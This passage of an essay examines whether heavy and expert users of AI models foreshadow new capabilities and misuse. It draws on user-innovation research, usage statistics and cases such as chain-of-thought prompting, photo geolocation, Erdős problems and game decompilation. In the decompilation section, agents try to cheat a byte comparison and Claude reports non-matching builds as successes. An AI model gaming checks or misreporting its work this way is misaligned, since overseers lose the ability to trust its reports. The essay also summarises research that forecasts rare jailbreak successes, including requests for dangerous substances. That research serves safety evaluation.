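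Studies that start from users' inventions come closer to measuring precision. Franke and colleagues cite Christian Lüthje's finding that 48% of innovations by surgeons at German university clinics had become commercial products or were expected to. In another study, evaluators thought 31% of mountain bikers' innovations would find many users if a company produced them. Both percentages include predictions, so true precision may well be lower, and both come from specialists with demanding needs. In national surveys collected by Kaulartz and von Hippel, the share of people who had developed or improved a consumer product for their own use ranged from 1.5% in South Korea to 9.6% in Russia. At these rates, a large country has millions of home-made improvements, so very few can ever reach a wide public.

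Researchers have also tended to choose favourable settings. Franke and colleagues picked kite surfing because user innovation was likely there, the main trend was clear, and riders could be ranked on it. Circuit boards had been getting denser for years before Urban and von Hippel chose density as their trend. The method did well where the direction of change was already obvious, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it works in fields where observers disagree on the trend.

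Urban and von Hippel considered how to judge an idea that lead users like and everyone else ignores. It may be too new for ordinary users to appreciate, or it may only ever suit a minority. Urban and von Hippel suggest comparing ordinary users by experience. If the more expert ones are consistently keener, the others may follow as they learn. If lead users themselves split into enthusiasts and people with no interest, the idea probably serves a niche. These tests are easy to run on a new way of using AI, since a developer can ask beginners and experienced users to try it and see whether interest rises with skill. Researchers would still have to check later whether the tests had predicted correctly.

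### What carries over to misuse

Researchers have also studied harmful inventions by users, though these fit awkwardly with work on product development. Flowers (2008), in *Harnessing the hackers*, points out that studies of user innovation mostly assume a friendly relationship between users and suppliers. He uses "outlaw users" for people who break that assumption, such as those who hack a product to remove its restrictions. Like a kite surfer with a faulty release system, they innovate partly because they want something that no legitimate company will sell them.

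Franke and colleagues found that riders further ahead of the trend were also more likely to innovate at all, and suggested that this is because manufacturers don't yet make what such riders need. A fraudster, though, may have to build a tool because it is illegal to sell, so building one is weaker evidence of being ahead among criminals than among riders. Observers would do better to look for people at the front of a trend, such as those attacking more targets with less human effort.

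The concept test has no good equivalent either. A company can send a product description to 60 engineers and ask what they would pay, but nobody can survey a representative sample of fraudsters. The nearest substitute is to test whether a method works for people less skilled than its inventor, because a method that needs its inventor's expertise can't spread far unless someone packages it for others.

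The greatest difference between product development and security is how a forecast affects its own outcome. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton observed, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes and can change the result. In product development, the prediction usually helps to bring about the result. A manufacturer that believes in a lead user's idea builds, advertises and sells it, so the idea spreads partly because of the prediction. Cinet's customers, for example, received most of the lead users' ideas whether or not they had been waiting for them. In security, a prediction usually makes the result less likely, because defenders block what they expect. The commercial record therefore overstates how well lead users predict, and a record of misuse would understate it.

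An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a developer receives 30 warnings in a year, each about a new kind of misuse. It quickly blocks 20 of the practices, and one spreads anyway. It leaves the other ten alone, and three spread. Four of the 30 warnings appear to have been right, a precision of 13%. But if all 20 blocked practices would have spread without the block, 23 of the warnings were right, or 77%. The developer can't tell from its own figures where the true value lies between 13% and 77%. The 30% rate among the ten practices it left alone is a poor guide to the other 20, because it presumably blocked the practices that worried it most.

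For minor abuses, such as getting a model to swear, a developer could narrow the range by choosing at random which tricks to block immediately and which to leave for a month. The tricks it left would be a fair sample of what happens without a response. It could not justify the same experiment with a method for attacking hospitals, so it would have to block the method and count how many separate accounts keep trying it. That count shows whether the idea is reaching new people even though it no longer works, but it will be too low if people hear that the method is blocked and don't try it.

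## What usage records show about the most intensive users

None of the lead-user studies counted how many people later took up an idea. AI developers are better placed to do this because they hold records of how much each account uses a model, with which tools and for how long. Heavy users make more attempts than other people, and some also get more out of each attempt. The same records help to separate these two possible advantages.

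### What volume and skill each contribute

Suppose a model does something unusual, such as solving a very hard problem or ignoring a safeguard, in a fraction p of its replies. If the replies are independent of one another, the chance that N queries all fail to produce the behaviour is (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each query, a person who sends 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and a person who sends a million has a 63% chance. Some people who send a million queries will see it several times, and others will not see it at all.

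A skilled user can raise p, the chance that a single query produces the behaviour. If their prompts or tools raise p from one in a million to one in 10,000, they need only 10,000 queries, rather than a million, for a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. While p is small, that chance depends almost entirely on N × p, where N is the number of queries, so raising p a hundredfold has about the same effect as sending a hundred times as many queries.

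For early warning, though, a user's skill is a better reason to watch them than their query volume, because some queries would occur only to an expert. A thousand people who send 1,000 queries each have the same 63% chance between them of eliciting a one-in-a-million behaviour as one person who sends a million, and a developer can search all their conversations if it knows what to look for. At a billion queries a day, such a behaviour would turn up about 1,000 times daily even without heavy users.

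### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer can estimate the effect of query volume before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a query which fails once may succeed on the thousandth try. For each query in a test set, they measure the chance that it produces a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

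They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the best query's score in a much larger set. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they can measure how the score rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and project it to the top 0.001%, the best query in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line at the far end of many distributions.

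For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries requesting instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single most effective query were within a factor of ten. The average error for these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some were far off, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

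These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the small and large sets always came from the same source. Real attackers rewrite a query after each refusal, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* leaves this kind of adaptation to later work. Developers can therefore use the method to forecast how often familiar kinds of attempt will succeed as queries increase, but they still have to learn about new kinds from the people who invent them.

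One experiment in the paper compares volume with skill, using two models instead of people. A tester with a fixed budget could buy many attack queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheap model, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, Sonnet's queries were better, but the budget was better spent on ten times as many from Haiku. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Their accuracy was 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

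Angell, Singhal and colleagues describe a related omission in safety evaluations in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They say evaluators search for inputs that lead to harm but pay little attention to harmful outputs that an input may produce only once in many tries.

### How far ahead the heaviest users are

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that power users used seven times as much reasoning as the median ChatGPT Plus subscriber. They used almost three times as much per message, so they must have sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's average employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, with more than five times as much per message and just under three times as many messages. Most of the difference therefore came from how much reasoning people used per message.

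The true gap is probably larger, because the comparison left out the more expensive Pro plan, the coding tool Codex and the API. It also covered only people willing to pay $20 a month, which is a bigger commitment in some countries. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average reasoning use, perhaps because only keen users there subscribe.

Companies also differ in how intensively they use AI. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* found that firms at the 95th percentile of use generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, from August 2026, instead compared the top 10% of firms with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. By June the top group was generating 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle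 group, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

Other people can be following heavy users even when the gap between them widens. Suppose leading firms use 10, 20 and then 80 units in successive quarters, and typical firms reach each level one quarter later. The leaders are ahead by a factor of 2 in the second quarter and 4 in the third, but in both quarters typical firms use exactly as much as the leaders did three months before. The delay in months is more useful for early warning than the ratio.

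### Why token counts measure depth poorly

An agent generates tokens at each step as it reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. A firm that moves a job from a chatbot to an agent can therefore climb the rankings without attempting anything harder. By June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT together. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) says this share reflects the length of agents' tasks as well as how often people use them. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of value, because a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

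Usage totals also don't show how few people produce most of the use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed Codex records for OpenAI's staff, outside organisations and individual customers. Among people in legal jobs at outside organisations, Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens, but only 1.9% for the average person. A few heavy users accounted for most of the total, so a firm's average use can rise sharply while nearly everyone there works as before.

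Johnston and colleagues recommend tracking how difficult tasks are, how long agents run, how many run at once and how often people reuse instructions. These measures are closer to what an observer wants to know, though each has faults.

### What practice and expertise add

Anthropic's March 2026 comparison of newer and longer-standing Claude users is the main evidence that people improve with practice. Longer-standing users led in success by about 5 points before any controls. The lead fell to about 3 points when Anthropic controlled only for the task, so part of the raw difference came from the tasks they chose. With further controls, the lead was 4 points.

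These controls cannot correct for people who leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed 60% of the time and the other half 80%, for an average of 70%. If 30 of the weaker 50 give up, the average among those who remain rises to 74%, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias, and also that early adopters may have been different from the start, for instance because more of them are programmers. To measure learning, it would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up and keep counting those who left.

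Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than time on the platform. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

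Verified success, the study's strictest measure, required hard evidence such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. The study compared sessions that had similar users and matched in type, estimated value, month and subject.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

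Experts' prompts also led to more actions by the agent, typically 12 compared with 5 for novices. A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The expertise ratings and the outcomes come from the same transcripts, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. One sign of expertise Claude looked for was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The relationship between expertise and outcomes may therefore be weaker than it appears in the table.

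If this holds, people who know a trade well are promising informants even if they can't program. But their advantage on ordinary work is modest. Expertise roughly doubles p in the formula above, far less than the hundredfold gain in the example. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so others can catch up more easily, since they need only a working knowledge of the subject. Rare behaviours may be different, because the study measured whether people finished what they set out to do, and few of them were looking for something nobody had seen a model do.

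### The longest agent runs as a forecast

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for early signs of change among the longest-running agents. It timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, ranging from 40 to 55.

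Anthropic takes these long turns as a sign of where autonomy is heading. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests users were learning to delegate more to models that could already handle it. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model can manage and the autonomy users give it. In further evidence from its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

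If there is an overhang, heavy users can show what other people could do with current models, though not necessarily what they will do. The records are harder to interpret from mid-January, when the 99.9th percentile began to decline somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions changed because of these newcomers and because people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

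New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users change nothing. Suppose an agent handles a million turns a week, so that 1,000 turns exceed the 99.9th percentile. New users then add another million turns, all short. Now 2,000 turns must exceed the percentile, and all of them have to come from existing users. The percentile therefore falls until another 1,000 of the existing users' turns exceed it.

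Conversely, a stable median can hide an increase in how much each person delegates. If each person's typical turn lengthens from 40 to 50 seconds over a few months, but new people keep joining at 40, the overall median can stay near 45 indefinitely.

To find out whether ordinary users later adopt heavy users' practices, a developer needs to track the same group of people over time. It could take everyone who signed up in October 2025, identify the 0.1% whose agents ran longest in November, and record what they were doing. The following May, it would check how many of the others had adopted the same practices, counting anyone who had left as not having adopted them. It should measure the heavy users' starting level in a separate month, because people chosen for one extreme month usually look less extreme in the next. OpenAI's figures for firms have a similar weakness because it ranks firms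 afresh every month, so some of the companies in June's top 10% may have been typical in January.

The February study's data on approvals comes closest to following people over time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They evidently stop checking each action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. However, only people who like the tool reach 750 sessions, so this comparison has the same survivorship problem as the one on success.

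Later data weaken the claim that better models had little to do with the trend. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, the longest turns recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics company Jellyfish, reports a stronger effect among the company's customers in spring 2026. It puts the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 above 150 minutes during early adoption and near 90 by late April. Early adopters are probably the keenest users, so they may account for part of that spike.

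Jellyfish's overall 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure, but the two figures do not form a trend. Jellyfish includes idle time, and its formula counts every turn as at least one minute, so its median of one minute is the lowest possible value. Its researchers examined a few of the longest runs. One had lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish, and in another the agent checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. A long run can mean that a user trusts an agent with difficult work, or only that the agent is waiting.

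Studies of usage records may miss rare practices entirely. To protect privacy, Anthropic's analysis of its API usage drops any group of actions that too few customers share. This can exclude new practices, because they start with only a few people.

### Whether other users followed

Johnston and colleagues provide the best later test because they measured the same practices in three populations. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff used these practices far more than the other two populations did.

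| Measure | OpenAI staff | Outside organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output tokens from Codex, not ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

Other organisations seem to be following OpenAI in one respect. Johnston and colleagues write that these organisations' use in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's in the second half of 2025, when its engineers had moved to agents more than other departments had. That implies OpenAI was roughly six months to a year ahead. Its other departments then adopted agents quickly. Codex's share of output in jobs such as law and recruiting rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to 75% within a month.

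If the same delay applies outside OpenAI, people in non-technical jobs at its business customers should be doing most of their AI work through agents by about spring 2027. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI reports that the number of legal workers using Codex each week at these firms grew 108-fold after February, compared with fivefold for engineers, but the growth started from almost nothing. OpenAI also sells Codex to these firms, so if the forecast comes true, that would be partly due to OpenAI's marketing.

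Among individuals, the clearest change is in the size of the tasks they set. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

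By the formula at the start of this section, the chance that a person sends at least one large request rises with the number of requests, even if the requests are no larger. If one request in 1,000 is worth eight hours, a person who sends 20 has a 2% chance of including one, and a person who sends 300 has a 26% chance. But more requests alone cannot explain both increases. If all users are treated as alike, the one-hour figures imply that people sent about 2.8 times as many requests, and the eight-hour figures imply 14 times as many. The difference suggests that people were also attempting larger tasks.

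This is reasonable evidence that a practice once confined to a few users became common within five months. It is weaker evidence that people learned it from heavy users, since the models improved over the same period and everyone may have moved to larger jobs at the same time. The sample was also not a fixed cohort, and the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Individuals who use Codex are also unusual, making up fewer than 1% of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex.

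Saved instructions, which OpenAI calls skills, spread even faster. The share of active Codex users who had used one in the previous week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Running several agents at once remained mainly a habit of OpenAI's staff, 28.6% of whom had at least five going at some point in a week. Someone looking for emerging practices in staff records from early 2026 would have found both, but only the use of skills had clearly spread by June.

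### Developers' own staff as lead users

AI companies have begun to present their own employees as a preview of other workplaces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, suggest that the company could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person rose as employees adopted new tools. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken employees half the working week. The company was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

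*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes a comparison between 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. The adopters went on to add much more code. But engineers did not adopt at random times, and starting a large coding project is a good reason to begin using agents.

Staff meet von Hippel's definition fairly well. They run into the limits of new tools before customers do, and gain a great deal from overcoming them. But their circumstances are hard to copy. OpenAI sets no limit on how much its employees use its models, and it ran training sessions to get them using Codex. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents worked for a combined 71 hours a day, which requires several running at once. A customer who has to pay for those hours may never find the technique worthwhile, however good it is. The Next Web similarly objects that near-universal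 use inside the company selling a product is not the same as natural demand.

Employees of AI companies also report much larger benefits than other people. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults who use AI at work how much time it saves on tasks that suit it. Among staff, 59% said such a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the others. The gap could mean that staff are ahead in using AI, that their work suits it better, or that they view their employer's product more favorably.

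Some evidence suggests that other employers are following. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This resembles the change in Anthropic's own recruitment, but the companies are its customers, and firms cut hiring for many reasons. The interviews were published only a month after the staff study, too soon to show which change happened first.

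AI companies also have a financial interest in these predictions, since the claim that everyone will soon work as Anthropic does implies higher future sales for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the staff study, which was published when Anthropic was expected to list its shares within weeks.

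Developers' own staff are more useful for anticipating accidents and new techniques than for anticipating crime. An employee who runs agents all weekend may discover how they fail, but has little reason to attempt fraud on a company account. To anticipate crime, developers have to look at outside users' accounts, including banned ones.

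## Unexpected capabilities that users found first

Outside users have sometimes shown what a public model can do before its developer or academic researchers wrote about it. Four cases have enough dated evidence to check who was first and how soon others followed. The capabilities were reasoning step by step, identifying where photographs were taken, proving mathematical results and reconstructing old video games.

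### Step-by-step reasoning in AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In 2020, paying players could use a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called "Dragon", while OpenAI still limited direct access to GPT-3 to selected testers.

GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong, as OpenAI's paper had reported. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, AI Dungeon players and other early users found in July 2020 that the model could solve such problems if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through them one step at a time.

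Gwern explains the gain with a calculation. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, it gets all five right 95% of the time. Writing out the steps made each one easier for GPT-3 and gave it somewhere to keep intermediate results, since its only working memory was the text it had already produced. GPT-3 rarely wrote out steps unprompted, probably because people rarely write out every step in the kind of text it learned from.

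The technique took patience. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes how one player got the model to add up a list by recursion, or repeatedly solving a smaller version of the same problem. One copy of the game returned the first number in the list while another kept a running total. The player almost quit several times. A reader who pasted in the same opening question only got advice to use a function called "recursive_sum()".

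Academic papers on the technique followed in 2021 and 2022, under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought". MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces part of the idea to 2017 work on explanations by Ling and colleagues, so researchers had thought of having a model show its working well before anyone played AI Dungeon with GPT-3. Users discovered that a large general-purpose model would do this on request, without extra training, about a year before the first of the 2021 and 2022 papers. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on worked solutions of this kind.

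It is less clear that anyone lost much by ignoring the players. Gwern writes that several academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, so they didn't need the players' help. People who want a model to do mathematics are likely to try it sooner or later. Whether the technique works also depends on the size of the model. In *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*, a user who tried the phrase on GPT-J, a much smaller model, reports that the model made up three numbers and added them together.

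### Locating photographs

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can manipulate images while reasoning step by step. Within days, users were posting examples of the models working out where photos had been taken. On 17 April, BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) described the trend as viral. A day later, *o3 model goes viral for spotting real-world locations* (Gülen, 2025) attributed it to "expert users".

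These users popularised the ability but didn't discover it. *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) pointed out in the same week that it had "been around for a while". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* suggests that OpenAI improved the ability inadvertently, and reports worries that people would use it for doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address).

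Users did run careful tests. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, found that ChatGPT's memory features had to be off, because o3 would otherwise use clues from earlier conversations. Sam Patterson, a strong player of the photo-location guessing game GeoGuessr, ran a more thorough test, which Willison (2025) recounts in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Patterson played five rounds against o3. The model's guess was closer in only two, but close enough in those for it to win on points.

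Patterson also gave o3 photos with false coordinates hidden in the file. One set pointed to a suburb of Bangkok, but o3 rejected it because the picture showed coffee-growing country in the Andes, so the model was not just reading the coordinates. Five rounds are far too few to rank o3 against human players, but the controls make it hard to dismiss the ability as a trick.

This case is a poor example of early warning. The practice spread from a few enthusiasts to the news in less than a week, so a developer watching its users would have learned of the danger when everyone else did. Only a test before release could have given the developer time to act.

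### Amateurs and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, many still open when he died in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, and in August 2025 he let visitors comment. The site attracted a community that included both hobbyists and leading mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

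Two of its users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, were in their early twenties and had met on a chat server about AI. Barreto is an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. In December 2025 they started giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they misled it into treating each problem as easier than it was. Price would also paste a proposed solution into a new chat, ask the model to check it, and repeat this until the result looked workable.

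By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, verified the proof's logic. Nobody could find an earlier proof. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, judged that the model had solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback.

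The amateurs were only briefly ahead of the laboratories. In the same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run its Gemini model on 700 open problems and solved four. A search of that size takes time to prepare, so DeepMind had probably begun before Barreto and Price announced their result. Even so, Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new solutions in the following months, although the companies had stronger models.

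That changed on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known 1946 question about points in a plane. People who had seen the solution of an obscure problem in January as a sign that models would soon do important mathematics were right within five months. Ten more advances followed on 1 August, and a mass release of mathematical results came in October.

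The amateurs' skill at prompting lost its value in about the same time. Problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, and mathematicians had been trying to solve it for about 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price solved it by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* notes that Price has no advanced training in mathematics, and Price reports being unable to verify the model's proofs. Barreto helped find mathematicians who would verify them, and Price and Barreto are co-authors with Tao of the paper on the problem.

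### Rebuilding commercial games

Decompilation means reconstructing a program's source code, which people can read and edit, from the finished program. The strictest version, matching decompilation, requires code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. Fans decompile old games to run them on new machines, modify them, or find glitches that help players finish faster. Decompiling a moderately sized game by hand took a team of volunteers years.

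Chris Lewis began decompiling Snowboard Kids 2, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game, in September 2024. Late in 2025, Lewis started running Claude in a loop, an idea borrowed from another programmer's post. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a script that picked the function, or small unit of code, that looked easiest. Claude tried to match it, with instructions to give up after about ten attempts without progress. The script then logged the result and moved on. The loop sometimes ran unattended for eight hours or more.

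At first Lewis guessed a function's difficulty from its number of instructions and branches. After a few hundred successes and failures, Lewis fitted a statistical model to the log and found that one of the original measures predicted almost nothing. In three weeks the loop achieved more than Lewis had in the previous three months. Willison reports that 25% of the game was matched on 17 November 2025 and 45% by 2 December.

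By October 2026 many people were using AI to decompile games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* lists GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo among the games that had recently passed major milestones. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how Maurice Heumann rebuilt a 2009 Call of Duty game in three months, with 83% of its functions matching byte for byte.

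On 15 October, decomp.dev, a hobbyist website that tracked such projects, announced that it was shutting down. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a basic working version of a game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Encounter also complained about people who took over volunteers' unfinished projects and others who used tokens just to raise their completion figures. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* adds that the site disabled its public index but kept its records of existing projects.

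The hobbyists' claim to have been first is narrower than in the AI Dungeon case, because developers already sold these models as programming tools and knew they could write code. People also did much of the work. TechSpot points out that many of the celebrated projects built on five or six years of volunteer effort, with AI finishing the last stretch. The hobbyists did show that an agent could keep working through thousands of small, tedious puzzles that had previously needed an expert's time.

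*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a reverse-engineering benchmark published in August, reported, by contrast, that agents still struggled to analyse finished programs. None of the five models for which Vals AI lists results, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fully solved a single game program. This is compatible with users' byte-for-byte matches, because the benchmark tests whether a model understands what a program does, which matching doesn't require. Lewis warns that matched code can be so ugly that it is hardly more useful than the original machine instructions. Still, someone who read only the benchmark would have missed a practice that was already spreading. The benchmark did not stay hard for long. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 88.0% at the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

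People can use the same methods to copy products that are still on sale. Small game developers told 404 Media that people regularly use AI to clone their games. Mostly working imitations of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software appeared in the same weeks. Companies that had followed Lewis's progress would have had most of a year to prepare.

### Why checkable tasks favour outsiders

In all four cases the model already had the ability, and users found a way to bring it out. Gwern argues in *GPT-3* that samples of a model's output can prove the presence of knowledge but never its absence. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 illustrates the second point. The model scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%. In a French-to-English translation test, OpenAI's prompt with ten examples did worse than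 a bare prompt with none.

A developer's failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while one outsider's success can show that the model has it. Outsiders also try tasks that few test teams would pay to try, such as one involving a snowboarding game from 1999.

Many attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the successes. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems, and a mathematician needs five hours to reject each wrong proof. Finding one success takes about 500 hours of expert time, which no amateur can get. If a computer checks the proofs, finding a success takes about 100 runs of the model and very little human labour. Matching decompilation also has an automatic check, and a person who uploads a holiday photo already knows where it was taken. An amateur who finds a new way to get legal advice or medical diagnoses from a model has no such check.

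The check must also be strict. Suppose a second chatbot accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the incorrect ones. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so only about one in six accepted proofs is correct. A formal proof checker, which tests every logical step, would accept only the 10 correct proofs.

Even a strict check tests only what it was designed to test. Heumann added the byte comparison because the first month's code ran but did the wrong things, and the agents at first tried to cheat the comparison. Claude tended to report a program that built with a non-matching checksum as a success, so Lewis had to specify in the tools that this counted as a failure. A formal proof check doesn't show whether someone has already published the result.

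Little is known about how much each of these people used AI. Heumann was a heavy user, at more than 500 billion tokens, and Lewis ran Claude for hours at a time, but nobody has published figures for the AI Dungeon players or for Barreto and Price. Locating a photo took only one upload and a $20 subscription. Heumann's costs suggest why amateurs can afford to keep trying. Heumann estimated that the tokens would cost about €1,200 through subscriptions, compared with at least $200,000 at the standard price. With a flat fee, failed attempts add almost no cost until the user reaches a limit.

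### Mistaken claims and the problem of hindsight

Four successes are easy to find in hindsight. An observer in 2020 would have seen the AI Dungeon discovery among hundreds of other claims about GPT-3, and The Atlantic did not cover it until April 2026. Hindsight can also influence the choice of end point, which strongly affects the apparent lead time.

| Ability | Earliest dated result by users | Later milestone | Time between them |
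|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | July 2020 | Standard in training by 2023 | About 2½ to 3 years |
| Locating photos with o3 | April 2025, after release | Viral by 17 April 2025 | Days |
| Solving Erdős problems | 4 January 2026 | OpenAI's unit-distance result, 20 May 2026 | 4½ months |
| Matching decompilation | November 2025 | decomp.dev's announcement, 15 October 2026 | 11 months |

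The lead for step-by-step reasoning would shrink to about a year if the milestone were the first academic paper. The lead for the Erdős problems would shrink to a few weeks if the milestone were DeepMind's January paper.

A fairer test includes the claims that failed. On Christmas morning 2025, ten days before their success with Problem 728, Barreto announced that a model had solved Problem 333, and believed this was the first case of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and said it was the second time this had happened.

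Professionals make the same error. OpenAI researchers had earlier said a GPT model "found" the solution to an Erdős problem, when it had only located a published one. DeepMind's team avoided this error in its January run, identifying nine of the 13 answers as old, forgotten solutions.

Other claims were too vague to check. In July 2020, Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3 etc* proposed a rough test for artificial general intelligence: passing as human in conversation and solving general problems. It suggested that examples from AI Dungeon already met preliminary versions of both criteria, though the same model could not reliably multiply unless a character talked it through the calculation. The post didn't specify what would count as failure, so nobody could score it as a forecast.

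Readers also saw mostly the best results. Gwern used to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, and three to five with GPT-3. A commenter on the recursion experiment warned that the examples most likely to spread would be those in which the human's work was hardest to see. Unless people publish their failures, an outsider can't tell how many attempts a striking result took.

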